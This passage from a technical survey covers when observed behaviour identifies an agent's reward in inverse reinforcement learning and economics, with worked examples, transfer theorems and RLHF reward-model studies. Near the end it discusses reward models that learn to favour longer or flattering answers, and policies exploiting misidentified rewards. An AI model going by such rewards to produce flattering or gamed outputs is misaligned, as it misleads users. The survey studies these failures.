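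Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested these ideas on an earlier model by Scott, in which the owners of American fields decide each year whether to plant crops. Switching between uses is costly, and behaviour can't determine all the switching costs, so Scott had set some of them to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model again without these zeros, instead treating the resale prices of farmland as a measure of the value function. A policy and its value function together determine the reward, so the prices supply the information that behaviour lacks. They rejected Scott's zeros on this basis, although the comparison depends on further assumptions about how the land market works.

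The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. Their predictions differed, even in direction, for an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which stood in for a tax on fertiliser. An increase of a known size would have passed the test, so the simulated increase presumably depended on the estimated costs.

The agreement about crop returns is an example of a more general result. Suppose the payoff of an action is a fixed part plus a coefficient times some market variable, such as the return on crops. If the market variable moves independently of the agent's actions and varies enough, behaviour identifies the coefficient but not the fixed part. Predictions about changes in the market variable alone, including changes in how much it fluctuates, don't depend on what we assume about the fixed part. This holds only if the assumed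 form of the payoff is correct.

In a model of a firm entering and leaving a market, setting one unknown amount to zero distorts the estimates of the others. The firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while it is active, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on these amounts, so they set one to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero, being active looks more profitable than it is, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why firms stay out or leave. The model then greatly overstates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, because it predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If researchers set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may go in the wrong direction.

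### Can choices reveal the discount factor?

So far, the learner has known γ. Economists often assume a value such as 0.95, because once an anchor is set, some reward fits the behaviour whatever γ is. In the two-state world, reward B produces a probability of 0.711 at every γ, so a learner that sets the reward for "go to s2" to zero learns nothing about γ.

An exclusion restriction can help. It assumes that some variable affects what happens later but not the current reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, discuss a petrol loyalty programme. A customer's points presumably don't change the immediate benefit of filling up, but customers buy more often as they approach the next prize. Someone who cared only about the present would have no reason to do this.

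In another example, American patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their total for the year reached $2,510, and the full price for a while after that. A patient who plans ahead may cut back before reaching the threshold, while one who ignores the future cuts back only afterwards.

Suppose an action has the same reward in two states, and the anchor's reward is zero in both. With a temperature of 1, the action's log-odds against the anchor then differ between the states by

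γ × (difference in how much the action raises the expected next value).

Many researchers assumed that such a comparison would reveal γ. But future value also depends on γ, so the equation can have several solutions. A small γ with a large difference in future value can explain the same choices as a large γ with a small difference. Abbring and Daljord give a three-state example in which γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit. They prove that, if the equation is informative at all, it has only finitely many solutions below any given bound less than 1.

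Some problems have at most one solution for γ. Replacing a bus engine resets the mileage, so the value of replacing it next period is the same whatever the mileage is now. This value cancels out of the comparison, and the remainder is proportional to γ. But for Zurcher, the exclusion restriction would require running costs to be the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves call questionable.

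Combining several exclusion restrictions can rule out false solutions, but sampling error in real data may prevent this. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, 0.17 and 0.90 solve one equation, and 0.07 and 0.90 solve another, so the discount factor γ must be 0.90. They then changed the choice probabilities by too little to show at two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, with no value in common. A method that allows for sampling error left two separate ranges for γ, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91, so the agent could be either very impatient or rather patient.

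People may also be present-biased, discounting the next period especially heavily compared with later ones. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses additional exclusion restrictions to separate this bias from ordinary discounting.

### Convention or claim about the agent?

Economists call the anchor a normalisation, a word that suggests a harmless convention like choosing metres over feet. They disagree about whether it deserves the name. Kang describes it as "a normalization, not a restriction". By contrast, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous". (This is the same Rust who studied the buses.)

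Both views can be partly right under Gao's definition, in which a normalisation picks one member from each class of equivalent explanations. An anchor does this, since every ambiguity class contains exactly one reward with the required anchor values. Kang is therefore right that an anchor excludes no behaviour. But the forecast for γ = 0.5 differs between members of a class, so an economist who bases it on the anchored reward is claiming that the agent actually receives nothing for the anchor action, or at least the same amount in every state.

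An exclusion restriction is an assumption about the agent that observed choices can sometimes refute. Suppose an economist sets the reward for "go to s2" to zero and assumes that "go to s1" has the same reward in both states. The agent then has no reason to behave differently in the two states, so any difference in its choice probabilities would contradict the model, as Abbring and Daljord point out. An agent with reward A passes this test, even though both assumptions are false for it.

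A normalisation can also become testable when combined with another assumption. Suppose the agent with reward A has a deadline, and its reward is the same at every step. At the last step it chooses each action half the time. If the normalisation sets the reward for "go to s2" to zero, then "go to s1" must also be worth zero in both states. The agent should then choose at random at every earlier step too, whatever the discount factor, but it goes to s1 with probability 0.711. The normalisation was compatible with any behaviour when there was no deadline, but here it is wrong. Gao cites models of how children develop skills in which routine normalisations turned out to be restrictions of this kind.

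Economists may be able to test an anchor with other evidence even if they can't test it with choices alone. Besides the farmland prices, Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite data on ships, whose scrap values vary greatly with market conditions. A model that sets the scrap value to zero in every state would be wrong by a different amount in each state.

### One model, two purposes

Rawat and Rust attribute the two fields' different habits to their goals. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy and whether it would make them better off. One study they describe estimated Danes' preferences for cars to simulate lower taxes on new cars, even though Denmark's high tax had barely changed in the past. IRL researchers mostly want to train a system that performs a task well. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers learnt drivers' preferences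 from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Recommending routes doesn't require the true reward, as long as the roads and the drivers' patience stay the same.

Both fields usually assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. This assumption also affects what behaviour can identify, because without it a surprising choice could reflect either an unusual preference or a mistaken belief. Where the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

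Researchers are also starting to combine the methods. Another study they describe applied adversarial IRL to readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. It assumed that a reader who quits receives nothing, then or later. This assumption replaces the requirement that the reward depend only on the state, which would make little sense when reading the next episode costs money. It is more plausible than an arbitrary zero, but it still requires that whatever readers do instead be equally attractive after every episode.

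Transport researchers use both traditions. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not correctly predict the effect of a toll or a road closure. The results of Kalouptsidi and colleagues help show when this problem arises. For a single driver, closing a road only removes an action, and a toll only adds a known cost, provided the learner knows how the driver trades money against time, so neither prediction depends on the anchor. But if thousands of drivers change their routes, traffic on other roads changes too, and each driver faces an environment that the learner has never observed.

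## Does a restriction make the learnt reward safe to use in a new environment?

A learner that only needs to reproduce an agent's behaviour can copy the agent's policy. The usual reason to infer a reward instead is transfer, which means using the reward where the old policy no longer fits, such as when traffic changes on every road at once. Ambiguity about the reward does the most harm in these cases, so restricting the candidate rewards could also help most there.

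### Why even a small change is unsafe

Without a restriction, any change to the environment, however small, makes the learnt reward unsafe to use. Skalse and Abate proved that even if the transition probabilities change for only one state and action, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment (Theorem 52).

Theorem 53 measures how different these rewards can be in the new environment. It uses the distance between rewards described earlier, which Skalse and Abate call a STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". If the distance is small, a policy chosen using one reward can't lose much as measured by the other. If it is large, some policies chosen this way lose a lot.

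Every ambiguity class has the maximum diameter of 1 after such a change, so some rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new environment. The same results hold for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never make a difference (Theorems 54 and 55).

Even a very small change in the environment can make a learnt reward unsafe. Suppose a robot moves around a dry grid, where its moves always succeed, and parks at a charger that gives a reward of 1 per step. A second reward function is the same but adds a bonus of 1,000 whenever the robot slips sideways during a move. The robot never slips on the dry grid, so both reward functions fit its behaviour. If the floor gets wet and the robot slips on one move in a hundred, the second reward function gives an expected bonus of 10 per move, and a robot that follows it never parks.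 If the robot slips on only one move in a thousand, a bonus of 10,000 has the same effect.

The example depends on rewards of unlimited size. If every reward had to lie between 0 and 1, and one move in a hundred slipped, a slip bonus could add at most 0.01 to a move's expected reward. A modest limit on reward size can therefore make small changes to the environment fairly safe, even though it doesn't identify the reward.

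### Blocking the proof is not enough

Limiting the candidates to state-action rewards rules out a slip bonus, which depends on the next state. The proofs of Theorems 52 and 53 then no longer apply, because they rely on S'-redistribution. But shaping combined with S'-redistribution can still turn one state-action reward into another. The resulting changes cancel under the old transition probabilities but usually not under new ones.

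Suppose that each action in the two-state world now fails with probability p, taking the agent to the state it did not choose. If the reward is x for each step in s1 and y for each choice of "go to s1", that choice has an advantage of 0.9(1 − 2p)x + y. For rewards that fit the old behaviour, this equals 0.9 − 1.8px. Reward F in the table gives 100 for each step in s1 and −89.1 for each choice to go there.

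| Reward | Chance of "go to s1", no failures | 1% failures | 10% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| C | 0.711 | 0.700 | 0.589 |
| F | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.000 |

At a 1% failure rate, B and F lead to opposite choices. For any failure rate above zero, we can construct a reward like F by making x large enough.

The restriction does help with some changes. Suppose one action leads to s1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.2. The expected value of any potential at the next state changes by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. The old shaping terms are still shaping terms, apart from a constant, so all state-action rewards that fit the old behaviour predict the same behaviour in the new environment. Without the restriction, Theorem 53 would apply to this change too.

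The proofs for a new discount factor rely on shaping, so they don't apply when only rewards for a single transition are allowed. But in the earlier example of an agent that could stay or leave for good, two such rewards fit the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 and gave different forecasts at γ = 0.5. To guarantee transfer, a designer has to check that candidates which fit the same behaviour in the old environment also lead to the same behaviour in the new one.

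### Preparing for every nearby environment

A designer may not know how the environment will change. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) asked when all the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour also agree in every environment close to the original. The agent may also have to obey safety constraints, which limit how often it can do certain things.

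By Theorem 4.12, the rewards agree for all nearby transition probabilities and all levels of the constraints if and only if they differ from the true reward by a constant. Identification up to shaping is therefore not enough. Some changes to the environment, like the one above, are harmless, but there are always harmful ones just as small. The theorem holds for any convex candidate set that contains the true reward, provided the agent's noise gives every action some probability, as MCE noise does. The proof finds two environments, as close to the original as we like, such that only rewards that differ by a constant agree in both.

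Constraints on the agent's behaviour add another ambiguity. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent chooses between two options, and the second is worth 2 more than the first. The agent would choose the second 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. Any advantage of at least 1.1 would produce the same 75%. A learner that ignores the rule infers an advantage of 1.1 and wrongly predicts that the agent will still choose the second option 75% of the time when the rule is lifted.

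Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can remove both ambiguities. The check is like the earlier one for features, but adds the costs that define the constraints to the shaping subspace. Behaviour identifies the reward exactly if no nonzero weighted sum of the features equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs (Proposition 4.14).

### Must a transferable reward depend only on the state?

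A state-only reward meets this standard if the true reward depends only on the state and the rank condition holds. Theorem 5.2 of Fu and colleagues states that if a learnt reward gives the right policy under all transition probabilities, it must depend only on the state. The theorem assumes that the true reward is also state-only. Without that assumption it would be false, because a true reward that depends on actions would itself give the right policy in any environment.

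Fu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that starts in a state S and can go to A, where it earns 1, or to B, where it loses 1. It then returns to S and chooses again. A learner could explain the agent's behaviour with a reward function that rewards the action leading to A and penalises the other. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent that maximises this learnt reward will go to B every time.

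The theorem has a short proof for state-action rewards. In an environment where every action leads to the same state, shaping terms can't depend on the action. Two rewards that always produce the same behaviour must therefore depend on the action in the same way, so if one is state-only, the other is too.

Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, but it is false for these. If the learner adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches, the added terms cancel under any transition probabilities, as long as γ stays the same. In the example, a reward of 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B would still work after the swap. Shaping fails under new dynamics only when the learner has assigned it to actions according to where those actions used to lead.

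Fu and colleagues' experiments show how much the restriction can matter. They used AIRL to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, and the robot crawled forwards on its hind legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8 and didn't move the damaged one forwards.

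### Transfer without full identification

A designer who knows the new environment in advance can work with a reward that is only partly identified. Rolland and colleagues consider a learner that has observed two agents with the same reward, each in a different environment, and must predict behaviour in a third. Their Theorem 11 shows that every reward that fits both agents gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if observing an agent there would reveal nothing new about the reward.

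We can check this condition by comparing the rank of the matrix described earlier, for the two observed environments, with the rank of a larger matrix for all three. The larger matrix adds |S| unknowns, and the condition holds if its rank is exactly |S| higher. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed agents but gives the wrong policy in the third environment. Such a reward can exist even after one successful transfer, like that of the low-rank rewards to altered grids in the experiment by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay.

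In Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, no number of agents identifies the reward, but observing four agents under different wind distributions was enough to find the optimal policy for any other wind distribution. This is probably because expected values depend linearly on the probabilities of the four wind directions, so if the four observed distributions are linearly independent, they determine the expected values for every other distribution.

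The investment model gives a similar result. The behaviour of two firms, with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, left most of the reward undetermined but was enough to predict what a firm would do at a volatility of 0.6. The shaping term that exchanges the cost of investment for the value of capital depends on depreciation but not on volatility. A learner can therefore ignore it in this prediction, but couldn't safely do so when predicting how firms would respond to faster depreciation.

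Observing two agents in the same environment with different discount factors can also be enough to predict behaviour at any third discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after another. On an open grid, for example, moving up and then left leads to the same cell as moving left and then up. Walls break this rule at the edges, but prediction still worked on their grid, so the condition isn't necessary.

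### When real data only almost identify the reward

These rank tests assume the learner knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the test succeeds but the transfer fails badly.

Their world has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent earns 1 for each step in state 1. In the first observed environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is small, the agent chooses almost at random in both, and it would do the same if its reward were reversed. With β = 0.01, the log-odds of the two actions in state 0 of the second environment are about 0.009 in size, with opposite signs for the true and reversed rewards.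 Even with 49,000 observed choices in that state, the choice frequencies predicted by the two rewards would be only two standard errors apart.

The error matters in a third environment, where an agent in state 0 can stay or move permanently to state 1. (The printed formula has the wrong state, but the reported loss matches this version.) With the true reward, the agent moves with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward, it moves with probability 0.04 and loses 4.81 of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonuses. Both rewards depend only on the state, so assuming a state-only reward wouldn't have ruled out the reversed one.

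Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angles between the shaping subspaces of the observed environments instead of using a yes-or-no test. If the angles are large enough, a reward that approximately fits two agents will approximately transfer to any transition probabilities. They also prove that a reward learnt from a single agent can transfer to slightly different environments. This doesn't contradict Theorem 53, because they limit the size of the rewards and accept a small loss. In the two-state world, if all four state-action rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forecast for 1% failures must be between 0.707 and 0.711.

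Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the agent next. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Their Theorem 3.7 splits the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from differences in reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. This second part grows with the square of the limit on the weights, so a tighter limit improves the guarantee if the true weights are still within that limit.

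Their experiments show how large the second part can be. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments, they tested each method on 1,000 environments it hadn't seen:

| Method | Worst loss in the new environments |
|---|---|
| Learner that chose the most informative environments | 0.126 |
| Learner that took each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.200 |
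| Reward learnt from one environment | 0.244 |

Learning a reward from one environment was worse than copying the agent's policy. In another test, the learner chose among mazes and often picked ones in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. If an MCE agent wanders at random through such a maze, the learner can infer that it values all the ordinary cells equally.

Another way to get more out of limited data is to use the new environment while learning the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) first fix an anchor, as economists do. Their coupled minimax method then solves the equations for both environments together, so that small errors in fitting the old environment's value equation cancel, to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain. The obvious method estimates the anchored reward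 from the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, which carries any error from the first step into the second.

In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states, the decision not to treat served as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment, the coupled method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy improved much less, with its loss falling from 0.171 to 0.168. Neither method corrects a false anchor, because both estimate the same anchored reward.

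### Errors in the model of behaviour

The learner may also misunderstand how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate say that a behavioural model tolerates an error if the learner still always recovers the information it needs. If the learner needs the ranking of policies in the original environment, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models tolerate only a wrong temperature, and the model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

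Suppose an agent with reward A has temperature 1, but the learner assumes it is 2. The learner then infers an advantage of 1.8 from the agent's log-odds of 0.9, and if it considers only state-only rewards, it returns 2A. This reward ranks policies correctly. It also predicts the agent's behaviour correctly at γ = 0.5 if the learner keeps using temperature 2, because the doubled reward and doubled temperature cancel. But if someone offers the agent an extra 0.5 for each move to s1, the learner predicts that the agent will make that move with probability 0.760, when the true probability is 0.802.

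Skalse and Abate also consider restricted candidate sets, and restriction barely changes which errors a model is robust to. Suppose a restricted learner with an inaccurate MCE model always recovers the order of policies. It must then return a candidate that orders policies as the true reward does and for which the model predicts the observed behaviour. Rewards that order policies the same way differ only in scale and in ways that don't affect MCE behaviour. The agent must therefore behave as the model predicts for a rescaled version of its true reward, which is equivalent to the model having the wrong temperature.

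Other errors can sometimes have the same effect as a wrong temperature. If the agent in the two-state world has reward A and γ = 0.5, but the learner assumes γ = 0.9 and considers only state-only rewards, it returns 0.56 times A. This reward still ranks policies correctly, because in this small world impatience changes behaviour in exactly the same way as extra noise. In larger worlds it usually doesn't. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 must choose between a prize of 1 at the next step and a prize of 1.5 a step later. It chooses the nearer prize slightly more often. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and knows the value of the nearer prize concludes that the later one is worth only 0.96. A patient robot that uses this estimate chooses the nearer prize when it should choose the later one.

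A restriction can make reward learning less tolerant of errors. If the designer fixes the size of the reward as well as the temperature, and the temperature is wrong, there may be no candidate that fits the behaviour. But a restriction can also make new uses possible. Without one, the learner can't forecast behaviour at γ = 0.5 even with a perfect model. Restricting the candidates to state-only rewards makes this forecast possible, and it stays correct even if the temperature is wrong.

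### Similar behaviour from opposite rewards

Even with the right model, a learner has only an estimate of the policy, so we would like a small error in the policy to cause only a small error in the reward. No continuous behavioural model guarantees this, including the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 72). For example, 0.01 times reward A and −0.01 times reward A are at the maximum distance from each other, but the agent goes to s1 with probability 0.502 under one and 0.498 under the other.

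This proof uses rewards that are almost zero, which few agents are likely to have. Skalse and Abate therefore consider requiring every reward to have a minimum size or a fixed size. Theorem 84 shows that fixing the size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can be large in ways that have no effect on behaviour. In the two-state world, A − B is pure shaping. We can make two rewards by adding 0.01A to it and subtracting 0.01A from it. After we rescale both to length one, they are still at the maximum distance, and the agent still goes to s1 with probability 0.502 under one and 0.498 under the other. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number brings the two policies as close together as we like.

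The construction suggests a restriction that does work, at least for noisy agents, as we can deduce from Skalse and Abate's other results. This restriction first removes from each reward everything that shaping and S'-redistribution can change, then fixes the length of what remains, say at 1. The remainders form a sphere in a finite-dimensional space. This sphere is compact, and so is the set of all pairs of remainders at least ε apart, for any ε > 0. The two rewards in such a pair always produce different policies, and the difference between those policies varies continuously with the pair. A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, so the difference is never smaller than some positive number δ. If two policies differ by less than δ, their rewards are therefore within ε of each other.

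With this restriction, the agent goes to s1 with probability 0.793 under the rescaled A and 0.207 under the rescaled −A, so the two are easy to tell apart. The argument also works if the length may vary between two positive limits. A lower limit alone is not enough, because an agent with very large rewards almost always takes its best action, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it ranks the others.

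Compactness guarantees that δ exists, but δ may be too small to be useful. The restriction also assumes that the agent's preferences show clearly in the environment where the learner watches it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's agent would violate this assumption, because its actions made almost no difference. However much that agent wants to be in state 1, almost nothing of its reward remains once we remove the shaping.

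## What happens when the assumption is false?

If the agent's true reward lies outside the candidate set, a learner can notice the error when no candidate reproduces the agent's behaviour, but not when a wrong candidate does.

### When no candidate fits

Suppose a learner in the two-state world allows only state-only rewards, which give the same odds of going to s1 from both states. The agent actually goes there with probability 0.711 from s1 and 0.60 from s2. No candidate produces both probabilities, but maximum likelihood still returns the candidate that makes the data most probable. If half the observations come from each state, this candidate matches the average probability, 0.656. The log-odds are then 0.643, and dividing by 0.9 gives a reward difference of about 0.71 between s1 and s2.

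This answer depends on where the learner watched the agent. The learner would estimate a difference of 0.94 if 90% of the observations came from s1, and 0.50 if 90% came from s2. More data make the learner more confident but do not correct its assumption. With 1,000 choices from each state, the standard error is about 0.05, even though the agent's reward does not depend on the state alone. For example, the agent might receive about 0.13 for each step it takes in s1 and a further 0.49 when it stays there. At γ = 0.5 it would go to s1 with probability 0.670 from s1 and 0.553 from s2, but the learner would predict 0.588 from both.

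The learner can catch this error by comparing the two frequencies. With 100 choices from each state, they differ by 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. With 1,000 choices from each, they differ by 5.3 standard errors.

For a linear candidate set and a noisy agent, each such test is an equation that the policy must satisfy. The number of equations is the number of independent log-odds in the policy, |S|(|A| − 1), minus the number of dimensions of the candidate set that affect behaviour. Stricter assumptions leave more equations, so they are easier to refute. The state-only set leaves one equation in the two-state world, and four features with identifiable weights leave 16 in a world with ten states and three actions. An anchor action leaves none, so an anchored reward always fits.

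An assumption can pass every test and still be false. A failed test doesn't show which assumption is false, because the agent might care about its actions or it might be more careless in s2.

### A robot that can tell when it doesn't understand

A robot that learns from people could use poor fit as a warning that its assumption is false. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) let a robot infer how well its candidates explain a person's movements. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the length of the weight vector fixed at 1. The robot estimates the weights together with β, the inverse of the temperature. β is high for weights that explain a movement well. If no weights do, the best explanation is that the person moved almost at random, so β is low for all of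 them.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate reward functions weighted three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which none of the three features measured, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.

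The same method can work while a person corrects a moving robot. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose someone tilts the cup upright and happens to bring it closer to the table. A push straight down would have lowered it with less effort, so the robot infers that the person probably wasn't trying to change its distance from the table, and mostly ignores the correction.

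In a study with 12 other participants, this reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The robot still couldn't learn the right objective without the missing feature.

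Confidence can also be low when the assumption is true. The agent that goes to s1 with probabilities 0.711 and 0.60 gets the same β as an agent with reward A and a temperature of 1.4, which goes there with probability 0.656 from both states. We can tell these agents apart by comparing their choices in the two states, but not from β alone. In one of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people asked to keep a cup close to the table lowered it gradually, although the ideal path under the robot's feature went down at once. The feature therefore seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly, even though it was the right one. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the feature.

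### When a wrong candidate fits well

The robot made the opposite error when the person started in a different position but the arm's path began and ended in the same places. People again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths now also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell only when it combined all 12 demonstrations, which included paths from people who ignored the laptop.

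*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this kind of error in rewards learnt from comparisons. In each comparison, a simulated person chose whichever of two trajectories scored higher on a known true reward. Tien and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons, then trained a policy on that reward. The tasks were to reach a target with a simulated arm, feed a person and scratch an itch.

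| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learnt reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learnt rewards gave the bad policies trained on them higher scores than the good policies, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the feeding task, almost all trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learnt to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a shorter distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

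Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal these errors because the new trajectories came from the same source as the old ones. In the two-state world, testing reward A on more behaviour at γ = 0.9 wouldn't reveal its error either. With noisy comparisons, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion". Restricting the reward to relevant features can reduce it. In the reaching task, performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had used a relevant feature in the wrong way.

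Removing a relevant feature does much more damage. In a separate comparison, a robot trained with a reward model that could observe the food fed successfully 97.3% of the time, but only 4.0% when the food was hidden from the model, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the robot had enough information to do the task and the failures arose because the reward model lacked the information needed to learn the reward.

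### Reward models for language models

Developers of chat models face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and a language model learns to write answers that score highly. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model may reward length itself.

Several methods prevent the score from depending on features the designer considers irrelevant. ODIN (2024) separates the score into a part for length and a part for quality. Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised statistical dependence between the score and a named feature, such as length or flattery. Both methods require the designer to know what to exclude.

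In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do without such a list. Their model, CausalRM, compresses the language model's representation of an answer into two sets of numbers, and only the first set can affect the score. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other set, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Other training terms limit how much information each set carries and ensure that the two together still describe the answer.

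CausalRM was 85.6% accurate on unfamiliar mathematics comparisons, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. Its average score varied less with answer length than the scores of ODIN and the 2025 method, even though those methods were given length as the factor to exclude. In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues replaced correct final answers to mathematics problems with wrong ones. CausalRM gave the altered version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model.

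One test of CausalRM added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On altered test data, CausalRM lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy relative to training on clean data, while the standard model lost 11.4. Nothing in the altered training data shows that the phrase is irrelevant, so this robustness probably comes mostly from compression. Removing both limits on information reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the second predictor reduced it only to 67.3%.

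Yang and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify the factors that determine people's preferences, up to an invertible relabelling. The theorem concerns data from several environments, which might be different groups of users or kinds of question. It assumes that:

- an answer's representation is an invertible mixture of relevant and spurious factors;
- environments differ only in the spurious factors, and preferences depend on the relevant factors in the same way everywhere;
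- the environments are varied enough that any set of factor values that isn't defined by the relevant factors alone has different probabilities in at least two of them;
- the learnt representation has the same distribution in every environment;
- the relevant factors contain just the information needed to predict preferences, and the learnt representation contains at least that much.

CausalRM trains on one set of comparisons without environment labels, so its training can't enforce the fourth assumption. The third assumption is false with a single environment, and if the spurious factors vary continuously, it is false with any finite number, because some set of spurious values has probability one half in every environment (by Lyapunov's theorem on vector measures). A representation could then encode whether an answer falls in that set and still be independent of the environment. The experiments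 are therefore better evidence for CausalRM than the theorem is.

Even if every assumption held, "relevant" would mean relevant to the people who made the comparisons. If they really prefer flattering answers, flattery is a relevant factor, and the theorem gives no reason to remove it.

### Wrong beliefs about the agent's options

A learner can be wrong about the agent's options as well as its reward. Suppose an agent with reward A is in s2 and stays there because it doesn't know that it can leave. A learner that assumes the agent chose to stay will infer that it prefers s2. Restricting the candidate rewards to multiples of A doesn't prevent this mistake, because the learner can still infer a negative multiple. Skalse and Abate found that, in general, restricting the rewards does little to make a learner more robust to errors in the behavioural model.

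*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the flashier, more expensive of two packets of peanuts because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The experiments tested wrong assumptions about a person's options in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set of available paths. Regret in the table is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. It is negative when the mistake happened to help.

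| Robot's assumed options | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot's mistake often didn't change its best policy. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with regret as high as 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from and demonstrated the least bad one. The robot assumed that better paths had been available and left out the even worse ones. Of the paths it considered, the person's was the longest and had the most lava, so it inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

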